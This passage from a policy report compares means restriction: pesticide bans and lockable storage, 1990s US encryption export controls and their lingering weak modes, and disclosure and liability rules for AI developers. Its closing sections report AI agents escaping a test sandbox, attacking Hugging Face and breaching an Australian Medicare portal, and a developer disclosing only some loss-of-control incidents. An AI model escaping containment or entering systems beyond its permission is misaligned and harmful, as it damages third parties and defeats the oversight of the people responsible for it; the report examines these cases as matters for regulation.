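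### Locks, licences and weaker products

The main alternative to banning pesticides was to keep them in use but lock them away, which the World Health Organization and the pesticide industry both promoted. Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, tested this in 180 Sri Lankan villages. A computer assigned 90 villages to receive lockable containers and 90 to continue as before. Researchers who did not know which villages had received containers counted poisonings for three years.

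In one trial, villages received 20,457 lockable pesticide containers, with no detectable effect on poisonings. There were 293 poisonings per 100,000 people a year in villages with containers and 318 in the others. The rate ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.08, which is consistent with a reduction of up to a fifth but not a larger one. After three years, about half of the households with containers were locking their pesticides away at least sometimes, compared with 5 percent in the other villages. A container works only if a family uses it every day for years and always keeps the key away from anyone at risk. The deposit limits that Finnish gamblers could set for themselves failed similarly, because they also depended on the people they were supposed to protect.

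This is the only randomised trial among the pesticide studies, but it measured something slightly different from the studies of bans. It counted all poisonings, whereas bans save lives mainly by making a poisoning less likely to be fatal. After Sri Lanka's bans in the 1990s, hospitals in one province saw as many pesticide patients as before but far fewer deaths. The trial also ran while later bans were taking effect, so there were fewer deaths for the containers to prevent. It recorded 47 fatal pesticide poisonings in villages with containers and 38 in the others. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, but they show no sign of a benefit.

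Licensing has a mixed record. Finland began to require an occupational licence for one insecticide in 1960, and suicides involving it fell from 1.71 per 100,000 people to 0.32 by 1973. Lim and colleagues calculated a rate ratio of 0.37 five years after the measure, a larger proportional fall than after any pesticide ban for which they could do the same calculation. Suicides by other methods did not change. Britain and Ireland introduced licences for a weedkiller in the 1970s, and deaths involving it appeared to rise. Britain had between 5 and 10 such deaths in 1971 and 30 in 1977. These numbers are small, and most of the licences date from decades before most of the bans.

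Lim and colleagues concluded that suicides fell more often after bans than after licensing. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, a later overview of reviews, reports this as a finding that bans were more effective. The Finnish case is a reason to prefer Lim and colleagues' more cautious conclusion.

More recent comparisons favour bans. *Paraquat at 63* (Utyasheva, Amarasinghe and Eddleston, 2025) covers the herbicide in dozens of countries and openly argues for banning it. From 1999, South Korea required sellers to be better qualified and to record buyers' details, but suicides involving paraquat fell only after the country banned it. Taiwan made shops lock paraquat up and record buyers' details, with little effect, and then banned it too. Comparing the lighter rules with the ban within each country avoids many of the differences that spoil comparisons between countries, because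 the product and most of the population stayed the same.

Even so, the history is one-sided, because governments whose restrictions worked had no reason to ban the herbicide. The countries that tried both are therefore the ones where restrictions failed. The United States still allows trained and certified users to buy the herbicide, Australia requires special authorisation, and New Zealand requires certified handlers. Utyasheva and colleagues acknowledge that such rules may work better where the state has the staff to enforce them. In India, the regulator approved the herbicide for nine crops, but farmers reportedly use it on 25.

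Manufacturers and governments also tried to make the product less dangerous. Additives meant to deter or protect people had little effect. Selling a weaker form helped more, but poisonings were still fatal more often than those from many other pesticides. In 1986, Japan combined a much weaker product with identity checks and a signature for each purchase. Pesticide deaths fell by 92 percent over the next 33 years, though farmers were also using fewer of the most toxic insecticides. China allows a rough comparison within one country. Rubbo and colleagues report that pesticide suicides there fell more steeply after complete bans in 2008 and 2016, and that the decline flattened after a partial measure in 2012.

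### What the bans cost farmers

The strongest objection to these bans was that harvests would suffer. *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning* (Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues, 2008) compared Sri Lanka's yields with those of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh from 1980 to 2005, and looked separately at rice and 13 vegetables. It found no drop after the bans of 1995 and 1998, even though two of the banned insecticides had made up 60 to 75 percent of imports in their class. The cost of growing rice rose steadily throughout, with no jump when the bans began.

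Yields vary so much with the weather that the study could have missed a small loss. Manuweera and colleagues say any loss was probably small because the agriculture ministry coordinated the bans and checked that each crop had another affordable pesticide, and because the banned products were no cheaper than their rivals. They warn that switching to newer, less toxic insecticides might raise prices significantly.

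Pesticide bans differed most clearly from drug bans in how few people had a reason to break them. People who were dependent on OxyContin needed a replacement at once, and heroin dealers could supply it. Farmers wanted to kill weeds and insects and cared little which product did it. People in a suicidal crisis mostly used whatever was in the house, so few of them would look for an illegal supplier. By the economists' test, the bans took away almost no lawful benefit, and the harm from substitutes, though real, was smaller than the harm prevented.

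Some farmers still want the old product, and a single country can do only so much to keep it out. French Guiana banned sales of the herbicide in 2007, but Utyasheva and colleagues report that people there can still get it because it is freely available in neighbouring countries. Unregistered supplies are also common in Burkina Faso and Mali. Britain and China prohibit its use at home but still make it for export. Since 2011 governments have failed to agree even to add it to the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty that requires importing countries to consent in advance to shipments of listed chemicals. The parties decide by consensus, so a few countries that feared higher costs or lost trade could block the listing.

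In 2002 Malaysia's government announced that it would phase out the herbicide paraquat by 2005. It reversed the decision in 2006, after the industry campaigned against the ban and farmers struggled to find alternatives, and instead required makers to dilute the product. Recorded deaths rose from 34 in 2006 to 187 in 2015, according to Utyasheva and colleagues. Nobody compared Malaysia with a similar country that kept its ban. Better reporting may explain part of the rise, but it probably doesn't explain all of a fivefold increase.

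The government restored the ban in January 2020 and let plantations use up old stock until the end of that year. Chan, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance of pesticide poisoning in an East and a West Malaysian hospital*, compared 212 patients from before and after the ban. The herbicide's share of pesticide poisonings fell from 35.8 to 24.0 percent. The death rate among all pesticide patients fell from 21.2 to 17.3 percent, but in so small a group the difference could easily be chance. The leftover stock would also have made the difference smaller.

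## Encryption: export controls on something that can be copied

Encryption software can be sent abroad over a phone line, and the sender keeps the original, whereas a farmer in French Guiana who wants the banned herbicide needs someone to manufacture it and carry it over the border. The United States still controlled the export of encryption software, and dropped most of the controls only in 2000.

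At home, Americans could make, buy, import and use encryption of any strength. But American intelligence agencies learned a great deal from intercepted foreign messages, so officials did not want American firms to sell foreigners encryption that could hide them.

### Licences for a munition

In 1954 the government put encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how the system worked by the 1990s. Thirteen of the 16 committee members who wrote it had clearance to see secret material.

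Officials judged applications case by case, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. They could take as long as they liked, refuse because a sale was against the national interest, and keep their reasons secret. No court could review the decision. The Commerce Department ran a second list, which covered most goods with both civilian and military uses. Its officials had 120 days to decide and could refuse only on specific grounds, and courts could review their decisions.

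Exporters therefore tried to get their products moved to the second list. By the mid-1990s it covered encryption of any strength for bank transactions, products that only checked a user's identity and, from 1992, mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Banks and American-owned firms abroad could usually get a licence to use stronger encryption themselves. Companies that wanted to sell strong encryption to the foreign public often didn't apply. Officials pointed out that they approved nearly every application, but vendors told the committee that they had dropped products after officials informally warned them to expect a refusal. In practice, licensing worked much like an export ban for strong encryption in mass-market software.

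In August 1995 the US government offered to move software with keys of up to 64 bits to the less restrictive export list if the keys were "properly escrowed", meaning that a third party held a copy which officials with legal authority could obtain. A few months later, the administration was still debating what "properly" meant, according to the National Research Council. Escrow helps a company that loses its own keys. But it creates a store of keys that a thief or a careless employee could expose, and foreign customers had little reason to want encryption that the US government could unlock.

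### What one more bit does

A key is a number, and its length in bits is how many binary digits it has. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a three-bit key has 8 and a four-bit key has 16. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work of trying them one after another.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a single $83,000 graphics computer to find a 40-bit key in eight days. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second, so trying all 2⁴⁰ possible keys would have taken 1.3 million seconds, or 15 days. The other key lengths in the export rules would have taken the same machine far longer.

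| Key length | Possible keys | Time for the 1996 machine to try them all | Export of mass-market software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | Easy from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | About 2,750 years | From 1996 with a promise of government access to keys; from 1999 without one |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | About 700,000 years | Proposed in 1995 for escrowed keys |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁵ years | From 2000, after one review |

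Going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the number of possible keys by 65,536 (2¹⁶). That put a 56-bit key far out of one student's reach but within a government's. A thousand of the student's machines would have cost $83 million and tried every 56-bit key in under three years, and hardware built for the purpose is much faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a computer that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

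Any fixed limit on key length also allows less protection over time. If the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every two years, the longest key an attacker can break on that budget grows by one bit in the same time. The committee found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

### The case for delay

Senior intelligence officials did not expect to stop the spread of encryption. They accepted that they would eventually read less foreign traffic, but wanted to delay that. Licensing also let them examine American encryption products before export.

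The controls had some success in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. The committee wanted to loosen them, yet it agreed that they had had a "nontrivial impact." It reasoned that they had clearly limited foreign sales of American products with encryption, which was what American vendors were complaining about. Few foreign firms sold anything comparable, and a government study had found no general-purpose software with encryption from a non-American maker. American companies also made over half of the world's information technology sales, so restrictions on them affected most of the market. The controls could therefore limit encryption in mass-market software, even though they could not contain encryption itself.

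Critics replied that encryption was already widely available. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, many of them foreign. The committee read the brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious faults. One British product accepted a key a single character long, and another recommended one master key for a whole organisation. The committee had no reason to think that American stand-alone products were any safer. Stand-alone products were also less convenient than a word processor or browser with encryption built in, so fewer people used them. The number of products available was therefore a poor guide to how much people used encryption, which was what concerned the agencies.

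The controls also slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, limited its free download to 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it. It offered a stronger version in a box, but many more Americans used the download. Microsoft shipped its Windows NT 4 operating system everywhere with a 40-bit module, which users could replace but often would not. The FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products in the United States, which was a benefit to an agency that relies on wiretaps.

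This is the best evidence for the controls, but it doesn't measure the delay. Encryption was rare both abroad and in the United States, and the committee blamed some of that on users who gave little thought to security. The United States is a poor comparison, even though it had the same software and no legal limit, because the export rules had weakened the American versions too. Nobody outside the agencies can say how valuable the messages that the agencies continued to read were.

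The controls were also least effective against the most important targets. Major powers designed their own encryption, which was practically unbreakable, and a hostile state was unlikely to respect the copyright on American software. The controls held back people who would use strong encryption only if it came inside a product they already had. Some of these people were of interest to intelligence agencies, but most were ordinary customers.

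### What lawful users lost

The controls left those customers less secure. The committee heard that intruders had broken into a multinational company's support offices in China and apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the site did not easily qualify for the informal exemption for American-owned firms.

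Export controls also affected products they were meant to leave alone. Kerberos, a program that verifies users' identities, contained a small amount of code that could also keep messages secret. To avoid trouble, most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code, including the part that verified users. One firm removed every encryption feature from a product, apparently unaware that some were exempt. Small companies without lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out.

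Vendors stressed lost sales, but nobody could count them. A foreign customer might avoid American bidders because of the licence delay or because they were too expensive, and a lost sale could be valued as the encryption feature alone or as the whole system it came with. Estimates of the affected market ran from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, and the committee declined to choose a figure. It treated the low end as a minimum that would probably rise quickly, and it expected larger gains for businesses that used encryption than for those that sold it.

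The controls could also harm the agencies they were meant to help. If foreign firms made the sales that US firms could not, the NSA would know less about the products on the market and have no say over where they went.

The National Research Council committee concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended relaxing the export controls gradually but not abolishing them. Products with 56-bit keys should be easy to export if their makers gave the government full technical details in confidence. The committee saw value in keeping some limits because they would "buy time" for the agencies to adapt.

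### How control gave way

By then individuals had shown how little the rules could do about copying. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, and gave it away. Somebody else posted it to an internet discussion group. Zimmermann had told people not to use or download it outside the United States, but anybody with an internet connection could download it. A criminal investigation targeting him for possible export violations became public in 1993, and the Justice Department closed it in January 1996 without charging him.

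The committee saw some logic in the investigation, since a couple of copies abroad posed no threat to intelligence gathering but 20 million might. However, the rules did not mention the number of users, so the only legal tool was a law against exporting munitions, and by then it was too late to recall PGP from the people who had it.

Another case made the rules look absurd. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* printed the source code of working encryption programs. When Philip Karn, an engineer, asked whether he could export it, the State Department allowed the book but not a disk containing the same code. Officials could argue that having to type in the code added an obstacle and a chance of error, and that any defence depends on several imperfect barriers. Karn sued and lost in the trial court in March 1996.

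Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, did better. In June 1992 he submitted the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle to the State Department, along with papers explaining it. Officials treated it as a munition that he needed a licence to publish. In 1995 he sued, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts accept such rules only in narrow circumstances. But in 1978 a federal appeals court had upheld the export rules for technical data closely tied to specific weapons, so he could not be sure of winning.

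The government's best argument was that software performs tasks. Judge Betty Fletcher of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, answered that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, as mathematicians use equations. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, she held that a licence requirement may delay speech only for a short, fixed time, and must allow a quick appeal in which the censor has to justify the restriction. The export rules failed that test, and the court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one on 6 May 1999.

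The ruling lasted less than five months. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), an order of 30 September, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before they could decide it. The case therefore did not establish in the appeals court that code is speech, although a 1997 district court ruling for Bernstein remains the leading one on encryption, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California)*. The case did make the legal position of the controls uncertain when they were already weakening.

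Political and commercial pressure had already begun to loosen the controls. In November 1996 President Clinton transferred commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build in "key recovery", another form of government access, by the end of 1998. In 1999 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit keys, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail software with keys of any length after a single review. It also exempted published source code from licensing, although embargoes on certain countries stayed in force.

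Several pressures worked together, and the record doesn't show which was decisive. Foreign suppliers were multiplying, online shopping needed strong encryption, and American companies feared that a reputation for weak security would lose them customers. Firms had also found legal ways around the rules, such as selling a product without encryption to a foreign partner, who then added it. In 1996, RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, had announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to write new encryption software.

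### The weak versions stayed behind

Software in the 1990s had to work for both Americans and foreigners, so web browsers and servers could use either strong encryption or a weakened "export-grade" mode. After 2000 nobody needed the weak mode. Programmers left it in so that old software would still connect, and many website operators didn't know it was there.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a weakness that let an attacker force some connections into the export-grade mode and break their encryption. In May another team announced Logjam, which exploited a different export-grade mode. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues traced the Logjam mode directly to the American export restrictions of the 1990s in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. For both attacks, researchers scanned the internet to count the servers that still accepted the weak encryption.

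| Secure web servers that still accepted export-grade encryption | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | FREAK, a week later | Logjam, March 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the million most popular sites | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% | Not given |

The FREAK figures come from computer scientists at the University of Michigan (2015). The 36.7 percent figure exaggerates how widespread the neglect was. According to the Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability*, Matthew Green, a cryptographer who helped coordinate the announcement, said most of these servers seemed to belong to content delivery networks, which host copies of many other firms' sites. When those companies switched the mode off, the share fell sharply within days. The figure for popular sites barely moved, because each owner had to act separately. A week after the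 announcement, the US Senate's site was still at risk.

The introduction to the Logjam paper gives 3.4 percent, not 4.9, for servers with trusted certificates, but the server counts later in the paper fit the higher figure. Apache, a widely used program for running websites, added a built-in export-grade setting in 2005, five years after the law stopped requiring one. A decade later, Adrian and colleagues found it on about 564,000 servers with trusted certificates.

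These scans counted servers at risk rather than victims, and neither team estimated how much had been stolen. The export rules were only part of the cause. FREAK also depended on bugs in browsers, Logjam on a flaw in how browsers and servers agreed on which encryption to use, and website owners had had 15 years to remove the weak modes. But without the rules, there would have been no export-grade mode to fall back on. The committee's 1996 estimate of costs included none of this, and an official weighing the controls then could hardly have quantified it.

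### Why software was harder to control than chemicals

Encryption software was hard to control mainly because it could be copied. A methamphetamine maker needs fresh ingredients for every batch, but one copy of a program abroad can supply everyone else with perfect copies at almost no cost. The controls worked reasonably well on encryption hardware, which companies have to build and ship like other munitions, as they do the AI chips that the United States now controls. A disk holding encryption software looks like any other disk, so inspectors can't recognize it by sight as they could a visible banned product. Open-weight AI models can also be copied and concealed in this way.

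The knowledge was public as well. Foreign mathematicians could read the same journals and books as American ones, and people could carry a method abroad in their heads. But foreigners lacked the skill to build encryption into popular software and the sales network to spread it. The controls could work only while American companies kept this advantage, and each year of restriction gave foreign competitors more reason to catch up.

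Encryption differs most sharply from chemicals in what happens when the product is weakened. Diluted explosives ingredients still do their household jobs, but weakened encryption fails at its only lawful use, which is resisting attack. A 40-bit key that let the NSA read a suspect's messages also let a student with a good computer read a customer's credit card order. Anyone with a serious reason to hide could avoid the weak keys by downloading PGP. The limits also affected people who had strong software, because both ends of a conversation have to use the same encryption. An American firm writing to a foreign partner had to use whatever the partner was allowed to have.

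## Disclosure and liability

A ban on something that people can copy works only if officials find the copies. Disclosure rules and liability apply to the company that made the product, and that company is much easier to find than the copies.

### From a published fact to a safer product

A disclosure rule reduces harm only if each of several steps succeeds. The maker must publish a true and relevant fact, and somebody must read and understand it. Then that person must act on it, perhaps by buying something else, or the maker must improve the product to avoid embarrassment. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) studied eight major transparency policies in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* and concluded that such policies work only when the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the firms that publish it.

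Restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles is the best-known success of disclosure. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county already inspected restaurants, but customers did not see the results. From January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a letter grade on a standard card, and most cities in the county soon required owners to display the card in the window.

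*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) matched inspection scores with the tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5 percent more than it would have with a B, and the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Some of that rise came from lenient scoring. Scores bunched at exactly 90, the lowest mark for an A, probably because inspectors overlooked a fault when a restaurant had just missed an A. But hospital admissions for food-borne illness also fell by 20 percent, which suggests that kitchens did become cleaner.

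The hospital figure made the scheme famous, and nearly 30 places around the world copied it, but a longer run of data did not support the figure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and that admissions were already falling. The original method also showed the same apparent benefit in neighbouring counties that had never changed their grading.

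In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that hospital admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but found no significant difference from the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the end of a regional outbreak would produce the same pattern. Nobody has overturned the findings on scores and revenue, so the grades probably changed where people ate, but it is unknown whether fewer people fell ill as a result.

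An independent inspector produced the grades, each grade was a single letter, and customers saw it at the door while deciding where to eat. Few disclosures have these advantages. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014), a summary of a book written with Carl Schneider, describes a clearer mortgage form designed by an American consumer agency. The form did well in laboratory tests, but at a real closing it is one of at least 50 forms, which often run to more than a hundred pages in total. Each disclosure a lawmaker adds takes up some of the reader's attention and makes the others less effective. Ben-Shahar concludes that mandatory disclosure cannot be fixed and that little would be lost by abandoning it.

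Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism of disclosure goes too far. One reviewer in The Regulatory Review objected that they ignore many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. Their criticism applies best to complicated facts addressed to ordinary buyers, such as the displayed odds that gamblers misunderstood. Disclosure can also reach regulators, journalists, rival firms and courts, who have the time and training to use it. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a review of environmental reporting rules, found that the rules often failed to change behaviour and that those with legal consequences showed the most promise. This matters for AI because hardly any chatbot users will read a safety report and, as with the laser torch, the people at risk may not be users at all.

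### What AI developers must publish

California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act now set the main disclosure duties for the most capable models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | A safety framework | A summary of the training data |
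| What officials see | Serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from a developer's own use of its models | Serious incidents | Technical documents on request and, for the riskiest models, serious incidents |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

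The two American laws put their main duties on frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. In addition to disclosure, the EU requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and protect them from theft.

California lets developers decide what goes into their safety frameworks. The bill prescribes no particular standards, according to the State Assembly committee that analysed it. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

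A developer that publishes a framework must follow it, which makes a voluntary promise legally binding. The weakness is that the developer writes the terms. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it believed it had complied, and the dispute was over what the company's framework meant. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

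An older law shows what can happen when firms decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that screen candidates with automated tools to have those tools independently audited for bias each year and to publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that candidates should receive. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers judge whether theirs do, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit is exempt or breaking the law.

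New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

Voluntary disclosure by AI developers has declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the drop comes from harder questions and a different list of companies. But companies scored low on training data, computing power and the effects of models after release, so outsiders have little to check a safety framework against.

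### Incidents outside the rules

SB 53's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security exercise, and the law did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that developers generally have to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. A deputy director of the state's emergency services office told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

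Voluntary publication was also incomplete. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the state's complaint, reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents in testing, but later acknowledged more than 80 to California's investigators. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but nobody outside the company can tell without descriptions of them.

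In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". During the delay, the portal's owners could not respond to the breach by checking their records or closing the gap.

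Reports under California's SB 53 go to the state's emergency services office and not to the victim, so a stricter deadline would not have ensured that the victim was told. Data breach laws are more useful because they require a company to tell the people whose information it lost. An equivalent rule for AI would require the developer to notify the owner of any system its agents entered, wherever the owner is and whether or not anyone was hurt.

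In August OpenAI asked California to toughen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. One sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other requires auditors to register with the state from 2029. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was building its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

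Auditors could address SB 53's greatest weakness, that developers supply all the facts. Newsom also told state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" for shutting models down, an idea he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). If those rules become binding, California will have moved from disclosure towards safety standards.

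### When the fact itself is dangerous

The case for disclosure normally rests on the assumption that more information makes people safer. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and gave no methods, and the companies had told the US government before making the announcement.

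A full account of a security flaw shows attackers how to exploit it, so researchers who find one in a product usually tell its maker privately, allow a few months for a repair and then publish. A weakness in cryptography is harder to handle this way because no single maker can repair it. Thousands of organisations have to replace their software, which can take years, and an attacker who copies encrypted messages today can read them later if the method of breaking the encryption becomes public.

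The companies said that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, and that they would finish their own switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. This gave other organisations a reason to hurry without helping attackers. But because the details are secret, a hospital with a hundred systems to replace may not know which ones are vulnerable, and independent mathematicians cannot check the result. Governments can do some of this checking. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

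When a developer tests whether its model can help make a weapon, a detailed report would show which questions produced useful answers. SB 53 lets developers leave out material that would endanger public safety. It also exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. This protects dangerous details but also hides whether officials act on the reports.

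### How a warning can protect the seller

Liability also depends on information, because victims have to know what hurt them and what the maker knew. Disclosure can supply that information, but it can also give the maker a defence.

From 1966, American cigarette packets carried a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Manufacturers then argued in court that smokers had known the risk and accepted it. Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since the 1940s, sued three manufacturers and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a jury found her 80 percent responsible for her illness but awarded her husband $400,000. An appeals court overturned the award.

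In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a federal law barring states from imposing their own rules on cigarette advertising also blocked claims that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings. Claims of fraud and broken promises could proceed, but the Cipollone family dropped the case. Between 1954 and 1994, smokers and their relatives brought more than 800 claims against the industry. They won two at trial and lost both on appeal.

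Tobacco companies lost their best defence, that smokers had accepted the risk, when the states sued. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover the money it had spent on treating sick smokers, and the companies could not argue that the state had accepted the risk. Lawsuits also forced them to hand over millions of pages of internal documents, which showed how much they had known. Lawsuits can thus reveal facts that no disclosure rule had obtained.

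In November 1998 the largest cigarette manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising. The other four states had already settled for about $40 billion. The manufacturers immediately raised the price of a pack by 45 cents, so smokers paid for much of the settlement. The effect resembled the tax that Becker and colleagues recommend for harmful goods, but it came 48 years after major studies linked smoking to lung cancer and 34 years after the US Surgeon General confirmed the link.

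Opioid makers paid only after most of the damage was done. Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin in 1996 with a label suggesting that the tablet's slow release would reduce abuse. The label was a disclosure, and it misled doctors. In 2007 an affiliated company and three executives pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug and agreed to pay more than $600 million, but sales continued. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion over as long as 18 years. The federal government counted nearly 645,000 American deaths from overdoses involving an opioid, including heroin and fentanyl, from 1999 through 2021.

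The Sackler family, who owned Purdue, withdrew billions of dollars from the company in the years before it filed for bankruptcy in 2019. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have shielded the family from further lawsuits, and a judge approved a $7.4 billion replacement in November 2025. Shavell's model includes firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, and Purdue's case shows that owners can help make a firm unable to pay.

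### The first large AI cases

The law has moved faster against AI developers than it did against tobacco companies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Cause was much easier to trace than in smoking cases because OpenAI's own investigation had identified its agents as the attackers.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed their safeguards for testing and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also relies heavily on OpenAI's public assurances that it ran such tests under strict control, which the state argues misled people. OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests better and adding monitoring.

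The state is suing under a law against unfair business practices, which allows penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could reach a far larger total by counting each person the company misled. The state's demand for orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models is more important than either sum.

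California also calls the testing a public nuisance, an interference with rights that the whole community shares. States used the same theory against opioid companies, with mixed results. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million in 2019, but the state's supreme court threw out the award in 2021, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's case differs because it concerns a company's own conduct, breaking into other people's computers, rather than the sale of a lawful product. But the state still has to show that the danger is continuing and that a court can order a remedy.

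Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The complaint also says that OpenAI replied with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. If the case goes ahead, the court can order OpenAI to produce those details, as courts did with the tobacco companies.

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the suit also relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs use these warnings as evidence that the developers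 knew the danger and carried on, whereas the cigarette makers used warnings as a defence.

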